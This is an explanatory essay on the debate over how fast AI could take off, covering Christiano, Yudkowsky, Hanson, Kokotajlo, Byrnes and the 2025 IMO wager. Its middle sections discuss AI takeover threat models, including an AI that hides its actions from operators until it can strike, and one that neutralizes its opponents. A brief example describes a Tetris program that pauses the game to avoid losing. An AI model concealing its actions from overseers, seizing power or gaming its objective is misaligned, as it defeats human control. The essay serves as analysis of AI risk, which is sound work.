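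Her account of the 1919 flight also shows how steady improvement can produce a leap. Aeroplanes were getting faster and flying further every year, but their speed made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic, which ships held, until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, they broke the record by a factor of four. AI could cross a similar threshold if several abilities that improve smoothly are of little use until the last of them is good enough.

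Others doubted the base rate. A participant in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, part of a series of debates in 2021, had looked at a roughly random sample of 50 technologies and found big jumps much more often than the 5 per cent others assumed. Another participant objected that some of these were jumps in how much people used something, such as petroleum, rather than in how well they did something they had long been trying to improve, such as heating their homes. Christiano's argument covers only the second kind of jump.

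### What falls if the jump goes

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised how the classic arguments fitted together. He separated two claims that people often make together. "Sudden emergence" means that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until one abruptly becomes extremely capable. "Explosive aftermath" means that progress is explosive once such a system exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* notes that it is often unclear which of the two someone means by "hard takeoff". Good's argument supports an explosive aftermath but gives no reason to expect the first capable machine to arrive without warning.

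In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long podcast interview, Garfinkel called the classic picture the "brain in a box", in which the world looks much as it does now until one laboratory has a single machine with a person's general abilities. If progress is smoother than that, people will encounter weaker versions of the danger before the fatal one.

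Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the same institute, had already written *A shift in arguments for AI risk* in February 2019. Published that May, it argues that three of Bostrom's conclusions depend on a jump: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Without these three conclusions, *Superintelligence* no longer shows that catastrophe is the likely outcome.

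Adamczewski found several newer arguments that did not depend on a jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace still worried about AIs with the wrong goals, but expected human values to gradually lose importance as such AIs spread through the economy. Their argument depends on the gap between AIs and people, rather than Bostrom's gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest, so having many evenly matched AIs would not protect people. Other writers feared that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value.

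These arguments were much weaker than the one they were replacing. Most existed only as a few blog posts. Few of the people making them had explained why the danger was specific to AI rather than common to any important technology, and the harms were seldom on the scale of extinction. Nor had anyone shown why developers could not correct an AI's goals while it was still weak. One reader replied that a fault can be obvious and still hard to fix, and that companies might keep using a flawed AI because it was good enough for now. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents in which governments argued over each one and nobody found a solution. That reader was confident only that a takeoff lasting two hundred years would be slow enough.

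This counts against the claim that better arguments won. Criticism had damaged the old argument, but people were moving to replacements that nobody had yet tested as thoroughly. The philosopher William MacAskill said in a podcast interview that many of the most prominent people had stopped pushing Bostrom's arguments, and that the new arguments had little in common with the old ones except their conclusion. When people keep a conclusion after dropping their arguments for it, one may fairly suspect that those arguments were never why they believed it.

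Martin replied that much less had changed than MacAskill thought. According to the old argument, an AI above human level in every relevant skill is enough for explosive growth. Christiano accepted that. He said in an interview that people working on alignment roughly agreed that progress would have exploded by the time AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. On Martin's reading, researchers had lost confidence only in the assumption that the ability to self-improve appears suddenly.

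He is right about the premises. But people dropped the assumption that had led them to expect a single AI in charge of the world, so a modest change in the argument changed the story a lot. Someone could still accept Good's loop and worry about an AI's goals, yet have good reason to stop expecting a singleton.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful technology has some forerunner but denied that the forerunner must have a similar impact. Nobody, he argued, had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at all, rather than flying 80 per cent more slowly than the one that worked.

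*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses an invented example to show how a smooth curve can feel like a leap. In the example, an AI's IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky thought there could be thresholds in an AI's situation too. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has strong reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, while one that can hide everything can strike. The two may be almost equally capable, and the weaker might come only a couple of hours before the stronger. He made the same argument about self-improvement, again using the nuclear pile analogy he had used against Hanson. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but perhaps only a month before.

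They argued longest over the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had cited in 2008 as a small change in brains with enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements remained. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so long before. AI developers do care about usefulness, so they should pick up such gains as they go.

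Yudkowsky answered that the result of evolution shows what is possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals produced brains general enough to build nuclear plants. He argued that some small change in design therefore brings a vast range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might make that change before less capable systems had spread through the economy. He accused Christiano of treating smoothness as the default and then just finding reasons why each counterexample might not apply.

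The chimpanzee case shows that a jump is possible, but it is a single case, and evolution was not selecting for the ability that jumped. Christiano's rule rests on many more cases, but none of them is a machine that improves itself. Yudkowsky conceded that current training methods might take a smoother path than evolution did, since they produced systems with a broad but "weirdly shallow" generality. The two found little besides a wager about AI in mathematics that could settle the matter soon.

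### Losing control before growth speeds up

Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. He expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads and stop builders from putting up houses, so useful AI might exist for years without showing up in the figures, but an AI trying to seize power would not wait for regulators' approval.

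Kokotajlo had made a fuller case against the measure in 2020, long before *AI 2027* and in the same year that he worked on AI Impacts' history of doublings. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. AI could cause that loss before it speeds up growth, because faster growth requires millions of firms to adopt the technology, while a takeover requires only that the AI neutralize its opponents.

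Kokotajlo's precedent was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and did not accelerate much until about 1850. Someone relying on growth figures for a warning would have seen it a century and a half too late. Kokotajlo cautioned against relying heavily on the analogy, and it differs from the classic takeover story in that several rival powers carried out the conquest over two centuries.

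The measure can also err the other way. Kokotajlo imagined a government that takes over its country's largest computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to overcome its opponents but so expensive to run that it would not transform the economy for years. Christiano's test would class this takeoff as slow, even though the world would have had almost no warning.

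Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could use each generation in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. The two disagreed about how quickly an economy can absorb a new technology, which neither could infer from the progress of AI itself. Kokotajlo's forecast also depended on the definition of a fast takeoff. He put the chance at 70 per cent in the ordinary sense of the phrase and at about 85 per cent by the doubling test.

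### Converts or newcomers

The essays came early enough to have caused the decline, but that does not prove that they changed anyone's mind. Grace wrote in 2018 that the debate had been disappointing in this respect. One reader of Adamczewski's piece suggested instead that the AI safety community had changed whom it counted as members. Some people had surely thought in 2010 that the main danger was bad people using AI, and by 2019 the community included more of them. If so, its average opinion could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

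New members probably account for part of the change, but not all of it, because most respondents to a 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues said they had lowered their own estimates for the single-AI scenario. MacAskill was one person who changed his mind publicly. Answering questions on an online forum in 2019, he explained that societies tend to be very cautious with new technology. He wrote that a jump was worth guarding against, but that he did not mainly expect one.

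Adamczewski acknowledged that many of the ideas in his piece were originally Garfinkel's, so the agreement between these two critics counts for less than it would if they had reached those ideas independently.

Not everyone who shifted did so because of an essay. In 2017, before Christiano and Grace published their essays, Yudkowsky wrote that he would no longer put the question in terms of a seed AI. He preferred to ask in general how an AI's power grows with more resources and further improvement, partly because programs had recently become much better at the board game Go without rewriting themselves. Clarke and colleagues sent out their survey two months after OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, then its largest language model, so some of their respondents may have been reacting to that as well.

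## The view that language models supplied evidence against the story

GPT-3 and later language models gave people reason to doubt the classic story without having to read an essay about it. Around 2014, a reader of Yudkowsky or Bostrom might have pictured a small project finding the secret of intelligence, followed by a few frantic weeks. By 2023, that reader could watch large companies buy more and more computers, train programs on much of the text they could collect, and sell the results by monthly subscription. It was sensible to become less confident in the story after noticing this mismatch, and that may explain most of the story's decline.

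People who had argued about AI for years admitted their surprise. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regretted not taking seriously the chance that AI would transform civilization within a decade. But he added that Yudkowsky seemed to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, neural networks kept improving with size in a way neither man had expected.

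Yudkowsky said something similar about himself in 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was already past the point where he had thought this kind of system would stall. In another interview he said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He had not thought enough about a period in which AIs would have some human abilities and lack others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't describe such systems. A 2024 retrospective in the magazine Quillette pointed out that the crucial paper on their architecture came out three years after the book.

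### What the models showed

Computing power was probably the biggest surprise for anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023), a LessWrong post that checks the two men's debate against later events, cites his guess that a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if it had the right program. Instead, AI progress relied on rapidly growing computing power. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program written for graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, a total increase of roughly 65,000-fold.

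If more intelligence requires a warehouse full of chips, an AI has to buy, rent or steal them, which takes time and which other people may notice. This counts against the story in which an AI becomes superintelligent overnight in a basement. It is weaker evidence that there will be many contenders, because very few organizations can afford that many chips. It also doesn't rule out that an AI doing research could find much more efficient programs for the chips already installed.

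Language models also differed from the seed AI in their dependence on human writing. The seed AI was supposed to work most things out for itself, whereas GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people who worked on the data, more than it lists for the architecture. There is no obvious reason why a system that learns by predicting human text would far surpass the people who wrote it, and any rich company can collect much the same text. But developers also train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Human ability doesn't limit that kind of training, so the dependence on human writing may last only through the early stages.

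Companies also sold useful but unreliable AI for years without any AI taking over. Christiano had expected this because of his rule that a slightly worse version comes first, while Garfinkel's "brain in a box" picture gave no reason to expect it. Developers saw faults in working systems and tried out remedies. A believer in the old story can still reply that a weak AI's behaviour is poor evidence about a strong one, which was the point of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Years of imperfect products show that AI did not go from useless to overwhelming in one step, but they don't rule out a sudden jump to overwhelming from the useful AI that exists now.

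Finally, several firms stayed close together in capability. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they had reached the same score on the same mathematics contest. Such a tie would be unlikely if one AI were already far ahead of all the others. But this one result can't establish how large the gaps between developers are, or whether a gap of a few months would still be small if progress sped up greatly.

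### Scoring the debate of 2008

1a3orn tried to judge whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by later events. To avoid choosing famous hits and misses from two long careers, 1a3orn used a single document, the collected debate that the two men published in 2013. Its roughly 700 pages include an in-person debate from 2011 and later summaries by both men. 1a3orn considered only predictions on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence, and mostly those that their author had made more than once.

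| Prediction, worded so that Yudkowsky is for it and Hanson against | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before emulated human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little, since both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will generally not help another much | Hanson |
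| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge is unimportant compared with the right architecture | Hard to call, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| Simple architectures will generalize very well | Hard to call, because Yudkowsky probably never made this prediction clearly |

Cyc is the point that counts most against Hanson. After EURISKO, Lenat decided that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so he started Cyc. Hanson thought Lenat's view was reasonable. Yudkowsky said that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, because its facts were only English words arranged in structures. Modern language models use nothing from Cyc. Hanson had partly conceded by 2011, when he allowed that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

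Hanson based his successful predictions on ordinary economics. He had expected commercial developers to converge on common standards, and they did, first on neural networks and then largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text, whichever developer makes it.

1a3orn judged overall that Hanson "probably does a little better than Yudkowsky". The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each item is given. Weighting Cyc heavily would produce a tie, but 1a3orn thought computing power mattered more.

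### What the critics said

In the comments, readers disputed several verdicts, including the one on exchanging knowledge. 1a3orn had argued that developers can adapt a language model to handle pictures, reuse one network's internal representations in another, and merge two related networks by averaging their numbers. One reader answered that two separately trained language models have almost no way to pass knowledge to each other directly. Averaging works well only for networks that began training together. Another reader thought Hanson would have been surprised by how much developers throw away by usually training new models from scratch. Others pointed out that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4.

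Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an exchange. Yudkowsky was largely right that one AI can't simply hand its concepts to another. But a rival can catch up without access to the leader's internal concepts, by reading a published method or training on the leader's output. Hanson's expectation therefore held up better on the narrower question of whether one project can leave the rest behind, though it would fail if the leader kept both its methods and its best model secret.

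One reader answered the verdict on computing power by imagining 2023's best AI chips being sent back to 2008. Researchers might have invented modern methods a little sooner, but the reader argued that they could have got pretty far on the hardware they already had if they had received the papers describing those methods instead. That would make ideas scarcer than computing power. Another reader observed that a trained language model can run on a laptop, so perhaps only the search for a good program needs a lot of computing power. A third, who was working with a small model at the time, replied that it was much dumber than the large ones and could not keep learning. Yudkowsky's claim about desktops was about a mind as capable as a human's.

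The strongest argument against this view was that simple, general designs had outperformed knowledge built in by hand. Hanson had expected powerful AI to need many specialized parts. One commenter took this to imply that training a single network on ever more computers shouldn't have worked. Yudkowsky had claimed that GPT-3 put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because it had a simpler architecture and broader abilities than even he had predicted. He recalled arguing to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no special region for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find the argument.

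1a3orn did find a dispute over how many insights human-level AI would take. Yudkowsky had suggested about ten, or perhaps just one or two that mattered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds more like Hanson's thousands of small insights. A critic replied that the main difference was more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and that the idea behind the transformer was very simple. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would change his view of intelligence if he saw "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer may be one, but it reached its present abilities through years of further spending and adjustment.

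Language models support part of each side of the old dispute. Their design is simple and general, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but they are useful only after absorbing an enormous stock of human knowledge, which fits Hanson's. The need for so much knowledge makes it harder for one project to pull far ahead, since rivals can obtain chips and text too. The simple design somewhat helps the old story, because if one design produces nearly all of an AI's abilities, a better design could improve nearly all of them at once.

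A reviewer of 1a3orn's post wrote, more harshly, that if people still argue over whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That criticism is fair for the last two items in the table, but it is too dismissive of the items on Cyc and computing power, where someone who held the wrong view would plainly have been surprised.

### AlphaGo Zero

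Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had used a different AI to argue that events supported his view. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games or features designed by experts. It used one neural network where an earlier version had used two. After three days it played at a superhuman level, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time.

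In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the program's success was hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that accumulated content is what counts, because it played better after discarding all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. He also noted that a single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying specialized parts from a wider market. Computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human play in about two years, without an AI redesigning itself, and he concluded that one doesn't even need self-improvement "to get things that look like FOOM". He added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the gains, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

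Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate unlimited practice and always knows who has won, whereas most human skills depend on facts that can only be learned from the world. He answered that people have access to those facts too, and still need centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If everyone's safety depended on AIs learning such facts slowly, he wanted people to write down that assumption and watch for signs that it was false.

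Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was very slight evidence for the fast-takeoff story. Computer science already had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He had never denied that a narrow tool could improve fast. He claimed that an AI able to do most of the work in the economy would need complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more would not let its owner overtake the rest of the world. He wrote that the way to settle the matter was to see how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be. He also estimated that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

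Language models are the broad systems that Hanson was waiting for, and they counted against parts of his reply. They acquired a wide range of skills within years, using one fairly simple design. But they also undercut Yudkowsky's reading, because the AIs with the broadest abilities had learned from people. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which hides information from players and is much messier than Go, also needed human games to get started. 1a3orn thought the question depended on whether AlphaGo Zero or GPT-4 was the better guide to future AI, and was unsure which was.

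The date of AlphaGo Zero is hard to reconcile with the view that observation alone caused the decline. Christiano and Grace published their arguments against a sudden leap only four months after AlphaGo Zero, when the most striking recent result in AI seemed to favour Yudkowsky. They had some evidence on their side, since the heavy use of computing power was already visible. But someone following only the headlines of 2017 would have had good reason to worry more about FOOM.

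### A wager on mathematics

People can easily argue about what old predictions meant when scoring them. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to reduce this problem by making new predictions during their 2021 debate. That autumn, as part of the debate, they also discussed results as they came out. Yudkowsky called one item in October "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". In November he said that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games, would contradict Christiano's view outright if the reports were true.

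Christiano and Yudkowsky's one clear numerical disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits (two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each). Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

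They staked credibility rather than money. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 16 per cent chance and another gives it 8 per cent. If the event happens, an observer who had trusted both equally should now trust the first twice as much as the second, which statisticians call one bit of evidence. If it doesn't happen, the observer should trust the second only about a tenth more than the first, because they gave that outcome 92 and 84 per cent. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought very carefully about mathematics contests, so a smaller change in trust would be reasonable.

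He also said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting computers to prove theorems.

In July 2025 two AIs met the standard. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both companies' language models scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving every problem but the sixth. Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that only Google had entered the competition, whose organizers confirmed its result, while OpenAI graded its own model's answers. The prediction market on the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, closed as a yes on 9 December, with Christiano's confirmation.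 Yudkowsky had won the wager on gold, though Christiano had been right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

Most forecasters had been further off than either of them. On one public question, the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Christiano's first guess had also been much lower than 8 per cent, and he raised it after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In a comment on the market page before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with convenient problems.

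The evidence for a jump is thin, however. Google's AI had scored 28 points the year before, with more specialized methods and more time, so a slightly worse version preceded this one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. The contest happened to include almost no problems in between that could have revealed new abilities. The result favours those who expected fast progress over those who expected slow progress, but because two companies tied, it doesn't favour one leading AI over many.

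### Evidence about the road

These predictions are all limited as evidence about takeover because they concern AI's development before it can do AI research, whereas Good's loop and Yudkowsky's FOOM concern what happens afterwards. 1a3orn deliberately scored claims that events could test before superintelligence exists, and the chatbots of 2023 were far from able to run a research programme by themselves. Someone could have predicted every feature of those chatbots correctly and still be wrong about the next stage, or the reverse.

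Yudkowsky made this argument in late 2021. He described his own forecast as business as usual "until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both men would extend the same trends until the end begins, so their forecasts for the next few years might hardly differ. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't point to those years afterwards and say the world had looked as he predicted.

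That rule applies to both sides. Years of harmless chatbots don't refute fast takeoff, because Yudkowsky's forecast also allowed for them. But Yudkowsky can't dismiss language models as evidence because they came before AI could do research, and still count AlphaGo Zero, which also came before then. In 2017 he said that the debate could begin to settle in favour of fast gains before self-improvement started.

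It is more reasonable to count all the evidence and ask how much of it would still apply once AIs do the research. The need for computing power probably would still apply, because AIs doing research would need computers to run experiments and train their successors. How much this would slow them depends partly on how much AI already speeds up research, which people have begun to measure. Reliance on human writing would apply less if AIs could learn mainly from their own attempts. The years of flawed but useful products are the weakest guide, because a fast takeoff might also follow an uneventful period. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear pile, which looks uneventful until just before it runs away.

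## The view that chatbots changed which dangers come to mind

Language models are good evidence about language models but weaker evidence about designs that nobody has built yet, and some people think this difference was overlooked after ChatGPT. They accept that the success of chatbots justified some loss of confidence in the single-AI story, but think opinion shifted much more than the evidence justified, because people treated the AI that everyone could see and use as the model for all AI.

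This explanation rests on salience, and so on a claim about how people judge danger. Psychologists have studied that since the 1970s.

### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports ten studies of this tendency, called the availability heuristic, with about 1,500 participants. In the best-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V was more common in first or third place in English words, and by what ratio. All five are more common in third place in words of three letters or more.

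Of the 152 participants, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters and 47 chose the third. The median answer for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. In fact, a typical text has twice as many words with K as the third letter, like "ask" and "make", as words that start with K. People find it easier to search their memory by first letter, so "king" and "kitchen" come to mind with less effort. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

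The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. Only eight consonants are more frequent in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman chose their five from those eight. For most other consonants, the heuristic would have given the right answer. Showing a bias therefore requires evidence that chatbots come to mind more readily than their relevance to future AI warrants, not just that people think of them when they think about the future of AI.

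The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to whole societies in a 1999 article on the regulation of risks. They described an "availability cascade", in which public discussion makes a danger come to mind more easily, so that it seems more plausible and people discuss it more. The cascade is partly informational, because people who know little about a subject take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. It is also partly reputational, because people repeat a view, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win approval or avoid scorn. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was the alarm of the late 1970s over chemical waste buried at Love Canal, near Niagara Falls. They thought the alarm went far beyond the evidence that the waste was making residents ill.

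Kuran and Sunstein wrote mostly about dangers that receive too much attention. But attention is limited, so a cascade about one danger can also lead people to overlook another.

### How a chatbot becomes a picture of the future

Steven Byrnes has made the fullest case that something like this happened to the old story. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he is a physicist by training who now does safety research at the Astera Institute and puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent. In June 2025 he published two long posts defending much of what Yudkowsky used to say. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes disagrees, and he complained that people increasingly use "AI" to mean language models, as if no other kind existed.

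Someone who talks to a chatbot every day correctly notices that it writes like a person and mostly does what people ask. It also has a short memory, since nothing it works out in one conversation lastingly changes the underlying model. When that user tries to imagine a far more capable AI, they can easily picture a cleverer chatbot with these same traits.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes recalls that he had long been unable to understand why people who work on language models put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent or less. Their writing made more sense to him once he deliberately pictured Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, getting steadily smarter and losing its odd faults until it was a general intelligence. He thinks this picture is wrong. It is also his own reconstruction of how his opponents think, so it can't establish that they reason this way.

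Byrnes is more persuasive about obedience. When a person behaves kindly, observers can usually conclude that the kindness isn't the first step of a ruthless plan, because nearly everyone has social instincts. He grants that the same conclusion is mostly sound for a chatbot, which gets its behaviour largely by copying human writing. He denies that it would be sound for an AI that had learned entirely by trial and reward, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess. Such an AI could understand what people want and not want to provide it. Years of pleasant conversations with chatbots would then have taught people to make an inference that fails for the next kind of AI.

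Researchers study and write about the AI systems they have. When Byrnes opened the Alignment Forum at random, he had to scroll past twenty posts before he found one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed that they would lead continuously to superintelligence. He also noticed that many researchers, if asked directly, agree that AI may change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question as if they expected no such change. This could well be an effect of availability, with people keeping a belief but rarely thinking of it when it matters.

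People then stop discussing other designs, partly because mentioning them becomes embarrassing. In the 2010s, safety researchers worried a great deal about AIs that do literally what their goals specify instead of what people meant. One program, built to play Tetris, paused the game forever so that it would never lose. After ChatGPT this worry became unfashionable and, in Byrnes's words, "almost a joke", because a chatbot asked for help making paperclips gives sensible help. He says colleagues treat the whole single-AI story with the same amusement. If he is right, this is the reputational part of a cascade, because few people want to defend a position their colleagues find funny.

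Byrnes may exaggerate the mockery. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that he had misread one of his examples. Christiano had mentioned Yudkowsky's expectation that powerful AI would come from a small group, but had not called it a failed prediction.

The best evidence that the mechanism is real comes from an alarmed reader who replied to Byrnes. This reader had let language models create a false sense of safety, and wrote that everyone had been pointing so intensely at scenarios based on language models that "I forgot to think about the case of non-LLM AGI". Another commenter was surprised that anyone found the post new, since Yudkowsky's institute had been making such arguments for a long time. The first reader agreed that many of the points were old. The reader therefore knew the argument and stopped using it without ever hearing it refuted. We can't tell from one case how often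 this happened.

### A debate that changed its subject

Byrnes had noticed the same shift two years earlier. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio debated the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell on the statement that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Byrnes found that all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would develop into it, although the statement doesn't mention language models or set a date.

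By Byrnes's account, Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might come in five to twenty years, largely because of what language models could do. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research, including his own. Mitchell thought that language models had fundamental limits and that LeCun's programme would fail too. Byrnes agreed with LeCun and Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but didn't see how that made AI safe. He wrote that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2123.

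He was most annoyed with his own side, because Bengio had seemed close to conceding that there was no reason to worry unless superhuman AI was less than twenty years away. Anyone who accepts that makes the whole case for worrying depend on the progress of one technology, and will feel obliged to stop worrying if that technology stalls.

Byrnes admits that there was a practical reason to talk about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines a reply from campaigners, to which he has no good answer. They had warned about AI in general terms for decades, and hardly anyone listened. Even most experts paid attention only once the warning was about the chatbots in front of them. This new warning, "a mutant cousin of our message", spread so much better that it drowned out the original. The prominence of chatbots therefore helped AI safety as a whole, even if it hurt the story with which the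 cause began.

### A design that could still surprise people

Complaints that a possibility is being neglected matter only if that possibility is serious. Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually discover a much more powerful kind of AI, "brain-like AGI", and he points to the human brain as evidence that it is possible. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes it runs more or less one learning method throughout. The description of that method has to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small. With the same brain design, humans have gone from living on the savannah to farming, doing science and building rockets.

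Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Developers compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering, and an AI that had the core would need far less of both. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI as clever and as fast as a person. Training would take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter estimated in 2025 that fifteen times as many operations cost about $200,000. At that price, the training would cost roughly $13,000.

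Byrnes also expects the step to superintelligence to be short. In *AI 2027*, AI developers do millions of person-years of research to get from an AI that is visibly on its way to general intelligence to one far beyond humans. Byrnes thinks that for a brain-like design this might take zero to thirty person-years. He guesses it would take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both points in the same week. He compares this to AlphaZero, which started from random moves. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above any human takes little more.

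The intelligence explosion Byrnes expects doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Bostrom's fraction divides the effort going into an AI by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027*, improvement is hard and gets harder, but effort grows faster because AIs supply it. Byrnes expects improvement to become easy once somebody has the right design, so ordinary effort by a small group would be enough. AIs that can do AI research would arrive near the end of the process and only shorten it. He disagrees with Yudkowsky here, but his scenario closely resembles the one from the 2000s, in which a superintelligence appears in a world that has otherwise changed little.

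If this is right, the record of language models is weak evidence about how takeoff will go. Developers have learned how much computing power a given improvement requires, but only for the designs they use. Byrnes points to a 2020 study of language models in which an older type of network and the transformer followed different curves, and he expects a brain-like design to have yet another. Years of useful, flawed products aren't evidence against his view either, because he expects the new design to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Language models make this more likely, since a new approach will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't.

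This last point makes the theory hard to test in advance. If nobody sees an impressive brain-like AI in the next ten years, that would fit both Byrnes's view and the view that there will never be one. His 2025 claim that language models would never become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever", could be proved wrong. He gave no argument for it in the post, but thought everyone would find out quite soon.

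Byrnes expected language models to remain productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools, but by September 2026 leading researchers were pointing to AI systems that had begun to do research tasks themselves. Such systems may also help to discover the design he fears. He had already said he wasn't sure he would care if they did, because his concern was what happens after the discovery.

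### What the critics answered

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes that most of Christiano's old argument applies to any design. He argued that the first brain-like AI will be inefficient, because nobody will yet know the best way to build it. It will therefore need a great deal of computing power, and whoever has a large data centre will build it first. Greenblatt expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would make the transition even more gradual.

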